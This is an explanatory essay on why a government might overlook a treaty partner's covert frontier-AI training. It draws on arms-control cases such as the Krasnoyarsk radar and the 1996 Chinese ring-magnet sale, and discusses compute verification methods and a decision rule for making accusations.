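# Why governments might overlook a partner's covert AI work

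## What a government decides after it detects a breach

Arms control agreements depend on verification, the measures one party uses to check whether another is complying. A government that learns through verification that a partner has cheated must decide what to do, and one option is to say nothing. Any government that joined an agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, would face the same choice if it detected a breach.

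Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to cap the size of training runs, the long computations developers use to produce a new AI model from data, and to declare every run above a certain size. A starts to notice odd things in B. A data centre that B registered for ordinary commercial work has drawn close to full power day and night for two months. A chip supplier's books show that it delivered several thousand more processors to the site than B declared. A former engineer at the company that runs the site tells one of A's diplomats that her colleagues were training something very large. A and B trade heavily with each other, and A's president, who negotiated the cap himself, is due to meet B's leader in five weeks.

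The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a similar international agreement. It would halt work towards AI far more capable than people, which MIRI believes would probably kill everyone if developers built it soon. Developers would report to inspectors any training that uses more than 10^22 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), along with all the code. To find anything unreported, the draft relies on supplier audits, satellite images, power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers. MIRI guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 Nvidia H100 processors would still go uncounted, so A's suspicion of covert AI work would be reasonable. Covert AI work here means training or research that an agreement forbids or requires a party to declare, done in secret by that party or with its knowledge.

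### From detection to response

After A detects signs of a breach, its analysts still have to judge whether the signs point to a forbidden run or to a busy commercial service. If they conclude that a forbidden run took place, A has to decide whether B's government is responsible, and not only a company on its territory. This step is called attribution to the state. A then chooses a response. It could complain privately, make a public accusation (an official statement that names a state or firm as responsible for a breach), impose sanctions, or use force.

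A government may fall silent at any point after detection. A's analysts may honestly find the evidence inconclusive, because the same chips do permitted and forbidden work. Their superiors may also prefer that finding, and an official who doesn't want a crisis can simply ask for more proof. At the attribution stage, B's government can reply that the company acted without its knowledge, and A may accept the reply without believing it, since a dispute with a company is less damaging than a dispute with a state. By the response stage, A can no longer cite doubt as a reason for silence. If it has good evidence of a breach and chooses neither to make a public accusation nor to respond, it is overlooking a violation.

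These silences look much the same from outside. A government that has decided to overlook a breach has every reason to say it is still studying the evidence, which makes the historical record harder to interpret.

### Iklé's argument

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote about this problem in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). Governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to catch a secret test. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes and summarises the article at length.

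Iklé argued that a state thinking about cheating cares whether it will come out ahead in the end, and that the chance of being caught is only part of that. If it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", good inspection will not deter it. An invented example illustrates how much the response matters. If inspectors catch nine violations in ten but the injured party responds to only one in ten of those detected, the violator faces a response to 9 per cent of its violations. Improving inspection to catch 99 in a hundred raises that to just under 10 per cent. Responding to half of the detected violations, with the original inspectors, raises it to 45 per cent.

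Iklé then went through the possible responses and found most of them weak. Economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and governments would struggle to sustain them. World opinion would fade because "memory is so short". He divided military measures into those that restore the situation before the agreement and those that punish. Restoring the old situation barely deters, since a violator gains if it goes undetected and is merely back where it started if caught ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). Punishment deters better, but it obliges the injured party to abandon restraint, spend more on defence and accept the risk of a faster arms competition, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice". In the AI case, A would restore the old situation by resuming the large runs it had given up. It would punish B by trying to outbuild it, which is what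 A signed the cap to avoid.

The response most likely to deter is also the one that hurts the responder most. Iklé wrote that the injured party might not want to jeopardise "long-term policies which seem more promising" than countering an evasion that has already succeeded.

This was a shrewd observer's forecast, made in 1961 without a body of cases to support it. The record since then is mixed. Roberts thinks Iklé foresaw the later disputes over Soviet compliance well. Roberts also counts more than thirty arms control measures that the United States joined in the next four decades, and infers that violations never looked bad enough to stop presidents from negotiating. But the count has another possible explanation, since a country that tolerated a good deal of cheating would also keep signing agreements. Negotiators did add mechanisms that Iklé had not expected, such as the standing US-Soviet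 commission of 1972, where the two sides could raise compliance questions. Penalties remained rarer. Arms control agreements usually specify none, according to RealClearWire's *The Big Nuclear Wink* (2025), a polemical opinion piece that starts from Iklé's question.

In one respect AI would be a harder case than a nuclear test ban, because a nuclear test either happens or it doesn't. Roberts points out that under later treaties the line between legal and banned work was less clear, above all in biology, where defensive work is legal and offensive work is not, and that some of the banned activity could take place in private facilities. A cap on training runs would resemble the biological treaty more than the test ban.

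### A rule for deciding whether to accuse

A simple inequality helps to keep the different pressures apart. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from no published model. A government accuses if

pV − (1 − p)F > T + R + L

Here p is the chance that the charge is true and the state responsible, V the value of exposing a real breach, and F the harm from making a false charge. On the right, T is lost trade, R the expected harm from a renewed race, and L the leader's own political loss. The rule gives silence a value of zero. The government has probability p of being right and gaining V, and probability 1 − p of being wrong and losing F. It suffers all three losses on the right whether or not the charge is true, because B will be angry either way.

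Solving for p gives the standard of proof that the government will in effect demand:

p > (F + T + R + L) / (V + F)

If trade (T), race (R) and politics (L) did not matter, the threshold would be F / (V + F), and a government would stay silent only when the evidence was too weak to justify the risk of error. Increasing T, R or L raises the threshold. Once their sum reaches V, the threshold is at least 1, and no evidence, not even video of the forbidden run, would lead the government to speak up.

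Five features of AI competition each act mainly on one term.

| Feature | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous dual-use compute (chips and data centres that serve permitted and forbidden work alike) | p | Lowers the chance that the signs show a real breach |
| Deniability through firms | p | Lowers the chance that the state is responsible |
| Commercial ties with the suspect | T | Raises the trade at risk |
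| Fear of starting a race | R | Raises the expected cost of ending restraint |
| A leader's stake in a signature AI deal | L | Raises the price of admitting that the deal failed |

The first two features compound because p is the chance that a breach occurred multiplied by the chance that, if one did, the state was behind it. If analysts put each chance at 80 per cent, p is 64 per cent.

F deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a government that makes an accusation and fails to persuade others bears part of F even when it is right. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, the "Yellow Rain" charge, but failed to build support for it. Roberts writes that many allies concluded that Washington could not keep its evidence straight, and that this doubt persisted when the United States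 later made charges against other countries. He adds that some allies must have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in penalties.

V is highest when somebody acts on the exposed breach. A government that expects no action therefore has less reason to speak, and its silence gives the next violator more reason to expect no action. Other parties to an agreement may not care much either. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. The politician who decides whether to expose the breach bears L personally, while V belongs to the whole country.

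MIRI's team would object that the rule understates V. It treats verification and enforcement as separate problems, and on enforcement it expects leaders who share its fear of extinction to go to extreme lengths, up to destroying another country's AI infrastructure. If V is survival, no amount of lost trade outweighs it. The argument is sound for leaders who share that fear, but MIRI grants that most don't today. The fear also raises R as well as V. A president who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has as much reason to fear a renewed race as to fear B's secret run, and might keep quiet to save what is left of the cap. MIRI's answer is force, which would stop the run without a race but would risk war, and the rule doesn't account for that risk.

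The rule also assumes a government must either accuse its partner or stay silent, but real governments can also complain in private or leak to a newspaper. A government may also hold back for reasons unrelated to these terms, such as protecting the intercept or informant that revealed the run.

### What the United States and China have agreed

As of early December 2026, no treaty limiting frontier AI development is known to be in force. The two leading AI powers have held some talks and reached a few spoken understandings, most less than three months old.

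The talks came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI), with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of his speech by the Russian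 state outlet Sputnik. He described the channel as a way to warn the other side promptly of a serious incident. The channel is useful for accidents, but it does not oblige either government to declare a training run.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

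On 20 November, after the delegation had gone home, Bessent also said on television that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. AsiaOne published Reuters' report of his remarks as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement widens a promise from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

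Trump made the other claim himself, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, confirms the remark and adds that nobody had said what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump's language has changed since September, when he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* reported. He may object to global rules but not to a deal between two leaders. That would reconcile the guardrails with his speech in Shenzhen, but it is a guess, since the policy has no published text.

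At present, a secret training run in either country would violate no agreement between the two, so evidence on how a government treats a breach has to come from elsewhere. Arms control offers real treaty violations, but none involve AI. Recent US-China disputes over chips, AI firms, hacking and trade are only proxies for treaty violations. US export controls are domestic laws that China never promised to uphold, so a smuggled chip does not show that China broke its word. Hacking may break the victim's laws and sometimes a political pledge, but it breaks no arms agreement. Trade disputes come closer. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* describes China's complaint in November that new American chip curbs violated the leaders' understandings, meaning the trade truce, although that agreement was about commerce.

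It is hard to say whether the proxies overstate or understate how likely a government is to overlook a broken treaty. A government may stay silent about a hacking campaign because exposing it would gain little, but might speak up about a broken treaty, where V is larger. However, a treaty would also raise L and R, because the government's leader would have a deal to defend and both countries would have reason to fear a race.

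## Why dual-use compute is harder to judge than the Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American spy satellite found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Soviet officials said it would track satellites, which their agreements with the United States allowed. Washington still called it a treaty violation, and maintained this until the Soviet foreign minister conceded the point in 1989. A suspicious data centre would also have a civilian explanation. Whether a government could reject it as confidently depends on what the government can see and how the agreement defines a breach.

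### A rule about where radars stand

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty) in May 1972. Each country promised not to defend its whole territory against ballistic missiles and not to "provide a base for such a defense". American negotiators reasoned that neither side would strike first if both stayed vulnerable to retaliation.

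The negotiators faced a dual-use problem with radar. A large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, can warn of an attack, and both governments accepted that use as legitimate. It can also track incoming warheads well enough to direct interceptors at them, a role known as battle management. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) explain in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that the radars mattered more to the negotiators than the interceptors because a state could stockpile interceptors in secret and deploy them fairly quickly. The Soviet Union needed five to seven years to build one of these radars and couldn't hide the work from satellites.

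So the negotiators wrote Article VI, which let each side deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border facing outward can detect incoming missiles but is poorly placed to manage a battle over the interior. Under Article XII, each side checked compliance with its own "national technical means", mainly satellites, and could not interfere with the other's.

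The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), a side document, made a radar's purpose relevant again. It ruled out most other phased-array radars above a set power but exempted those for "tracking objects in outer space". American negotiators had wanted the right to approve such radars, then asked only for advance notice, and got neither.

### Why the cover story failed

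The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 750 kilometres from the Mongolian border, the nearest one, and faced north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to Pentagon figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Give 3 U.S. Lawmakers a Tour of Controversial Radar Site*. An early-warning radar in that position plainly broke Article VI. Moscow's only defence was to claim the exemption for space-tracking radars.

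The radar's design counted against that defence. The antenna face pointed towards the horizon, so it couldn't detect objects passing directly overhead, and it was larger than the job required. The Soviet Union already had smaller space-tracking radars with dishes that could swivel. Koch and colleagues add that even critics of President Reagan's policy on Soviet compliance found the explanation unconvincing.

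The administration was slow to speak publicly about the radar. In early August 1983, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) complained that it had been "strangely silent". American diplomats raised the radar in the standing US-Soviet commission a few months after its discovery, and the public findings became firmer over the following years. On 23 January 1984, Reagan reported to Congress that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). His letter of 1 February 1985 dropped the "almost certainly" (Reagan Library, 1985). On 10 March 1987, his *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987) claimed "conclusive evidence" that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track missiles, and called it a "clear violation". Reagan wrote that continued construction and the lack of any credible alternative explanation had strengthened the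 assessment. By December 1988, the administration was calling the radar "a significant violation of a central element" of the treaty.

Outsiders, including allies who had doubted Washington's Yellow Rain charge, could check its charge about the Krasnoyarsk radar for themselves. In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed a photograph from a Swedish commercial satellite service that appeared to confirm the charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

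Washington also never had to prove exactly what the radar was for, because its location broke the treaty whether it was meant for early warning or battle management. US agencies agreed on the violation but disagreed about why the Soviets had built the radar there. According to documents released later and described in *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), the CIA concluded in June 1986 that the radar closed the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and that its builders had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. Reagan's public reports meanwhile suggested that the radar might be part of a nationwide missile defence. NATO allies were unimpressed by that argument but agreed that the radar was illegal.

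### Inspectors on the site

In early September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took three Democratic members of the House of Representatives to Krasnoyarsk, with several staff members and two American scientists. They spent four hours at the radar and took about 1,000 photographs. On 8 September they announced that it did not violate the ABM Treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). They had found a shoddy building that was at least two years from completion and had no protection against a nuclear blast. The State Department replied that nothing they had seen altered its conclusion.

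The two sides were closer on the facts than this exchange suggests. According to Koch and colleagues, the visitors didn't believe the space-tracking story either. They thought the radar was meant for early warning, but argued that it could not yet be a violation because it was unfinished. The administration held that the violation began with construction, since the treaty was supposed to give years of notice before anyone could operate a national defence. A visit could not settle this dispute about the meaning of "deploy".

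Soviet officials privately knew that the radar broke the treaty. Vitaly Katayev, a senior staff member in the Central Committee's defence department, had acknowledged this in a memo of December 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev offered a one-year halt to construction in October 1987, but the following summer a Foreign Ministry official still told reporters that the station would track "space objects", as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions in September 1989. On 23 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Supreme Soviet that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) also quotes his claim that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman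 calls this dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed a memo two years earlier about how to bargain over the radar.

The strength of the evidence only partly explains why Washington spoke up. Reagan hadn't negotiated the ABM Treaty, and he was promoting a missile defence programme of his own, so the charge carried little political risk for him at home. His administration was also willing to make accusations on much weaker evidence. In the same January 1984 report, it called some Soviet nuclear tests a "likely violation" of a separate limit while conceding that the evidence was ambiguous. Good evidence mattered more after the accusation, because it left Moscow with only one excuse, which hardly anyone outside believed.

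The accusation also led to little penalty. Koch and colleagues found no US response designed specifically for the radar. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later, while the radar was still standing, he signed the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

### What a data centre gives away

Satellite images can show a large data centre, its power lines and its cooling equipment, but not what the chips are computing. Nothing visible about the building indicates its purpose, as the direction of a radar does. The operator can also switch the chips from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software.

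Analysts also have less time to judge a suspected run. Washington took six months after discovering the radar to conclude that it was "almost certainly" a violation, and the radar was still there, half built. The suspected run in the example of states A and B had lasted two months. By the time analysts reach a judgement, the run may have finished and the site may have returned to ordinary work.

Inspectors or intelligence agencies could look at four kinds of evidence, each of which answers a different question.

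Inspectors can work out what a site could do by counting its chips, and they can install cameras to make sure that none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that governments could start doing this immediately if they had physical access, and prefer tracking chips through the supply chain, which is narrow, to searching for secret buildings. But inspectors can learn little from a site's capacity about how it is used. Suppose that a site has 10,000 chips of the H100 class and that each performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a rough figure for training. Together they would pass 10^22 operations, the level at which MIRI's draft agreement requires a report, in about 42 minutes. Any large commercial site could break such a rule many times a day.

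Power draw shows how hard the chips are working, but a training run and a popular commercial service can both keep a site near full load for weeks. Power readings are more useful for checking the operator's declaration. If the chips used far more electricity than the declared jobs needed, the declaration is incomplete. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power and similar outside measurements could reliably identify the type of work if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it. They think the chances improve if inspectors get temporary access to the code to learn what each kind of job looks like on that site.

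Network traffic can help show whether a site is training a model or serving users. Training one large model requires thousands of chips to exchange updates continually, while a service that answers users can run on small groups of chips that exchange very little data. Heavy traffic across a whole site therefore suggests training, but not necessarily forbidden training. A cap on large runs would leave smaller ones legal, and a busy laboratory may have dozens under way.

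Workload records come closest to showing whether chips were used for a forbidden run. The operator logs every job, and a verifier repeats a sample of them on separate machines to see whether the results match. The verifier then adds up the chip-hours and checks whether enough remain unexplained to hide such a run. This works only if both governments trust the machines that repeat the jobs, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", and only if the operator hands over the records.

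The closest equivalent to the ABM Treaty's rule on siting may be a limit on the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe clusters of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each cluster and very slow ones to the outside. These clusters could serve text to users but could not efficiently join a large training run. An agreement could require this layout at every site a party registers for commercial service. Inspectors would then need to check only the wiring, much as American analysts needed to check only the radar's location and direction, but the inspectors would have to be inside the building. Laboratories that do permitted training would also need an exception, and Moscow used the treaty's exception for space tracking to justify the radar.

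### One breach among 200 sites

A sign that usually accompanies a breach can still be weak evidence of one. Suppose a country has 200 large data centres, one of which is in breach, and a sign appears at 90 per cent of sites in breach and 5 per cent of innocent ones. About ten innocent sites would show the sign, so a site that shows it would probably be innocent. The numbers are invented, but the same calculation would apply to any real monitoring system.

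When the analysts check all 200 sites, they have a 0.9 probability of finding the sign at the guilty one, and they can expect to find it at about ten of the 199 innocent ones (199 × 0.05 = 9.95). Any particular flagged site therefore has about an 8 per cent chance of being the guilty one (0.9 / (0.9 + 9.95)). The analysts could also look for a second sign that has the same error rates and is independent of the first.

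| Signs present at a site | Expected guilty sites | Expected innocent sites | Chance that the site is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 9.95 | 8% |
| Two | 0.81 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Three | 0.73 | 0.02 | 97% |

The jump from 8 to 62 per cent holds only if the two signs are independent, and real signs would often share a cause. A site that is busy with lawful AI training will show both high power draw and heavy traffic. If half of the innocent sites with the first sign also have the second, the probability given both signs is only about 14 per cent. Evidence of a different kind, such as the former engineer's account in the example of A and B, is worth more because it doesn't depend on how busy the site was, although she might have misunderstood what she saw or have a grudge.

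A single sign could give 95 per cent confidence of a violation only if it appeared at about one innocent site in 4,200. The Krasnoyarsk radar came close to that standard, because hardly anyone would build an early-warning radar deep inside a country and facing inland for a permitted purpose. No outside measurement of an ordinary data centre is likely to come close to it.

If a government wants to stay quiet, its officials can truthfully say there is still a 38 per cent chance that the site is innocent, and ask for a third sign, which may take months to obtain. They can also deny that they are overlooking a violation, since it is arguable whether 62 per cent amounts to good evidence. Doubt about whether the state was responsible strengthens their case. If they put the chance that the partner's government was behind a real breach at 80 per cent, the combined figure falls to just under 50 per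 cent. Under the decision rule, that is too low to justify an accusation if a false charge would do as much harm as a true one would do good.

A government that wants to make an accusation can use the same 62 per cent figure. Its officials would write "probable violation", as Reagan's did about a banned Soviet missile in 1984 after admitting that the evidence was somewhat ambiguous. Some governments would also stay silent for honest reasons, because accusations made at 62 per cent confidence would be wrong in nearly two cases out of five.

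### What inspection would expose

Closer inspection could make a site easier to judge, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that most attempts at arms control fail over inspection. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but what it reveals may also help a rival attack or outcompete that state. If no level of monitoring can show compliance without exposing the state too much, the two sides can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

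In one model, a state that may arm in secret chooses whether to let another state monitor it. Monitoring makes the other state more likely to detect any arming, which makes a promise not to arm more believable. It can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race, because inspectors may bring back targeting information or recruit spies. If the first state opens up enough to guarantee compliance, the monitoring state may be tempted to break the deal and use what it has learned.

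Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared Washington would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise limited arms that each side could monitor on its own. The ABM Treaty fits this pattern, and Krasnoyarsk shows that such monitoring could work well when the forbidden object was a radar 80 metres tall.

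AI fits the monitoring model badly. To settle whether a training run was forbidden, an inspector would need to see code, data or detailed records, which could reveal how a company builds its AI models or what work it does for the military. A rival that stole the trained AI model would gain most of the value of the run. The monitoring model also leaves out part of the difficulty because it allows for missed breaches but not false alarms. False alarms are the main problem in the example of 200 data centres, and resolving them would mean inspecting innocent sites as well as guilty ones.

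The trade-off also affects a government that already has proof of cheating. Coe and Vaynman compare this trade-off with research by Carnegie and Carson on states that hold such evidence. A state that publishes its evidence may lose its ability to detect the next breach, and other countries may become less willing to comply once they learn of the cheating. By 1987, a Swedish company was selling satellite photographs of the radar, so publishing them revealed little about how a government gathered intelligence. Publishing an intercepted message from inside an AI company would reveal much more.

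### Proposals to reduce the doubt

Researchers have looked for ways to check a data centre without learning its secrets. The most detailed overview is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, that has not been formally peer reviewed. It describes six layers of verification and says that each, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself.

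Three of the layers are technical. Security features built into AI chips could record what the chips have done. Devices attached to the cables between chips could compare the traffic with the operator's declared work. Sensors could measure power use and similar signals to estimate how much computing took place, and secure machines could then check that the declared jobs account for it. In each case, trusted equipment would do the analysis confidentially, so the foreign government would learn little beyond whether the declaration was true. The other three layers, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

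If the layers are as independent as Baker and colleagues believe, they would provide the kind of evidence used in the calculation above, where a third independent sign raises confidence from 62 to 97 per cent. But the researchers say that although the layers that depend on people could start soon, nobody knows how well they would work against a government that can choose loyal staff and intimidate the rest. They also say that states could probably get round the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially, and that many of the devices don't exist yet.

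Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view a year earlier. They think countries with enough political will could verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, but that most of the methods they reviewed require years of research first. One of the more promising methods is to fit a secure processor beside an AI chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

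Until such devices are ready, they suggest that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for them. That is reasonable as engineering, but it is open to Coe and Vaynman's objection. Most of the methods governments could use today are either intrusive or uncertain, and most of those that would protect secrets exist only as designs. A government that signed an agreement now would have to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres or accept considerable doubt about everyone else's.

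Negotiators could recover some of the clarity of the Krasnoyarsk case by making obstruction itself a breach. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that other parties could presume the refusal concealed something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Governments can establish that a guard turned an inspector away, or that a site held thousands of undeclared processors, without working out what the chips were computing.

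The weakness of such a rule is that each breach looks small. Koch and colleagues report that, according to Russian commentators, Soviet planners expected Washington to find the Krasnoyarsk radar quickly and accept it as a minor technical violation. The planners misjudged Reagan, but a government with more to lose from a quarrel could easily decide that a blocked inspection was a technicality.

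## How a company's role eased the 1996 dispute over Chinese ring magnets

In 1995 American intelligence learned that a Chinese company had sold ring magnets for centrifuges to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The dispute was about who was responsible, whereas nobody had doubted that the Soviet state built the Krasnoyarsk radar. The US government was confident that the sale had happened but said it could not show that China's leaders had known about it. In May 1996 it dropped its threat of sanctions in return for a promise from China.

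### A $70,000 sale

The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation sold the ring magnets to the A.Q. Khan Research Laboratory in Kahuta, whose enrichment plant was not under international inspection. Ring magnets help suspend the spinning cylinder in a gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium for reactors or bombs. According to *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a September 1996 background report by the Congressional Research Service for American legislators, the company reportedly delivered 5,000 magnets in three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995. They cost about $70,000, or $14 each. In 1992 China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers to help other countries build nuclear weapons.

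Washington didn't announce what it had found. Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, told a Senate subcommittee in April 1997 that "compelling information" had arrived during 1995 and had led to intensive diplomacy in early 1996 (U.S. Senate, *Proliferation*, 1997). The sale stayed secret until the *Washington Times* reported it on 5 February 1996, according to an account by the reporter who broke the story, published by the Hoover Institution. Nobody can tell whether the administration would have disclosed the sale without the leak.

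Once the story was out, the administration had to deal with a sanctions law, a 1994 amendment to the Export-Import Bank Act noted in Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*. The bank is a government agency that helps foreign customers pay for American goods. If the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, found that China had "willfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, the bank would have to stop supporting sales to China. NPR's *No Sanctions For China* (1996) reports that the threatened sanctions would have affected American projects in China worth $10 billion. That is more than 140,000 times the price of the magnets.

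Boeing and Westinghouse told the White House that sanctions would hurt their business. Westinghouse had deals pending with the company that had sold the magnets. At the end of February, Christopher told the bank to suspend new financing for a month while he sought more information, and the suspension was then extended. Einhorn said that for three months the United States acted as if sanctions were in force and approved no loans. But the Congressional Research Service records that the bank approved a loan guarantee for a sale of Boeing aircraft in mid-April.

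Officials disagreed about what Beijing had known. John Deutch, the CIA director, reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials of some rank had probably approved the sale, and the defence secretary agreed. Officials from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative's office objected that there was no solid proof. Observers noticed that the doubters worked for the departments that promoted trade. Washington had other reasons for caution. China had fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan in March, and Christopher wanted Beijing's support for talks on a Korean peace treaty.

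On 10 May the State Department announced it would not impose sanctions. Its spokesman, Nicholas Burns, said there was "not a sufficient basis" for finding that sanctionable activity had occurred, according to CNN's *Sanctions averted, China says it upholds nuclear treaty* (1996). The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China would "not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities", meaning those that international inspectors do not monitor.

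### How the blame stopped at the company

The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* compared the deal to a consent decree, in which a defendant agrees to stop doing something without admitting to having done it. The company's role made this possible because Christopher could accept ample evidence that a state-owned company had sold the magnets and still find no proof that senior officials knew. The company therefore took the blame, and the government avoided the charge that would have triggered sanctions.

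Beijing never had to give an account that an investigator could disprove. Its negotiators would neither confirm nor deny the sale. They said any sale would have been a routine commercial transaction of no interest to top officials. Senior Chinese policymakers then assured Washington that they had been unaware of the sale. Washington accepted the assurance, and Beijing gave its promise about the future.

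Einhorn's exchange with Senator Carl Levin a year later shows that the administration had let the sale go unsanctioned without determining whether it was a wilful violation. Einhorn first said the government had concluded that the sale did not break the sanctions law. Levin asked whether it had concluded that there was no wilful violation or had only been unable to conclude that there was one, and Einhorn corrected himself and said it was the latter. He had already told the subcommittee that legal sanctions required a much higher standard of evidence than a policy or intelligence judgement.

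Einhorn thought Beijing's ignorance was believable, and not only because China claimed it. The sale was tiny, the magnets were unsophisticated, and China's export controls treated them as general commercial goods. Similar magnets are used in stereos and windscreen wipers. But Einhorn also said that exports of specialised nuclear equipment seemed to need central approval, and his prepared statement described these magnets as "custom-built". Gary Milhollin, a law professor who testified after him, said they were made specifically for centrifuges. If that is right, bad controls could explain why specialised parts for a bomb programme passed through the system as ordinary hardware, but so could an official who knew what they were for. The National Security Archive (2004), which collects declassified records, thought the sale might show central authorities losing control of firms, but noted that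 the American intelligence reports were still secret.

Beijing told Washington that it had removed the official responsible at the company. When Levin asked why, Einhorn said China was embarrassed by the publicity and by what the sale revealed about its controls. The punishment let Beijing show disapproval without saying what it had known. Washington had considered sanctioning only the nuclear corporation, but it imposed no sanctions on the company either.

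Washington did suspend financing and press for a commitment, so it did not fully overlook the violation. It could also avoid sanctions without pointing to a company's role. In the same months China sold anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran, and Burns said there was "no question" about the transfer. James Lilley, a former ambassador to China, told the subcommittee that the central authorities controlled such sales, so Washington could not easily argue that China's leaders were unaware of this one. But the relevant law applied only to "destabilizing" numbers and types of weapon, and the administration found that these missiles did not meet that test. A government determined to avoid sanctions can probably find some other term in the statute to rely on. The company's role made this easier in the magnet case, because outsiders can rarely check a finding about what Chinese leaders knew.

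### The bargain and its critics

The best argument for the deal is that China's future conduct mattered more than the magnets. American officials tacitly admitted that Pakistan could make such magnets itself, so punishing the sale would have done little to slow Pakistan's programme. In the deal, China promised not to give any assistance to uninspected facilities and agreed to hold talks on export controls. By April 1997 it had told Washington that it was drafting its first nationwide controls on nuclear dual-use goods. Einhorn later said, in *Einhorn on PRC Nonproliferation*, that he knew of no Chinese transfers of equipment or material to Pakistan's uninspected programme since the pledge. He also argued that threatening sanctions often works better than imposing them, since a government that has already been penalised has less reason to improve.

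Lilley, who disliked the administration's policy, thought the penalty was the problem. He saw no sense in withdrawing $10 billion or $20 billion in financing over a sale of this size. He preferred the 1991 sanctions, which had denied China satellites and supercomputers it particularly wanted, although he admitted that their effect was temporary. In the decision rule, a smaller penalty would have reduced T, the trade at risk.

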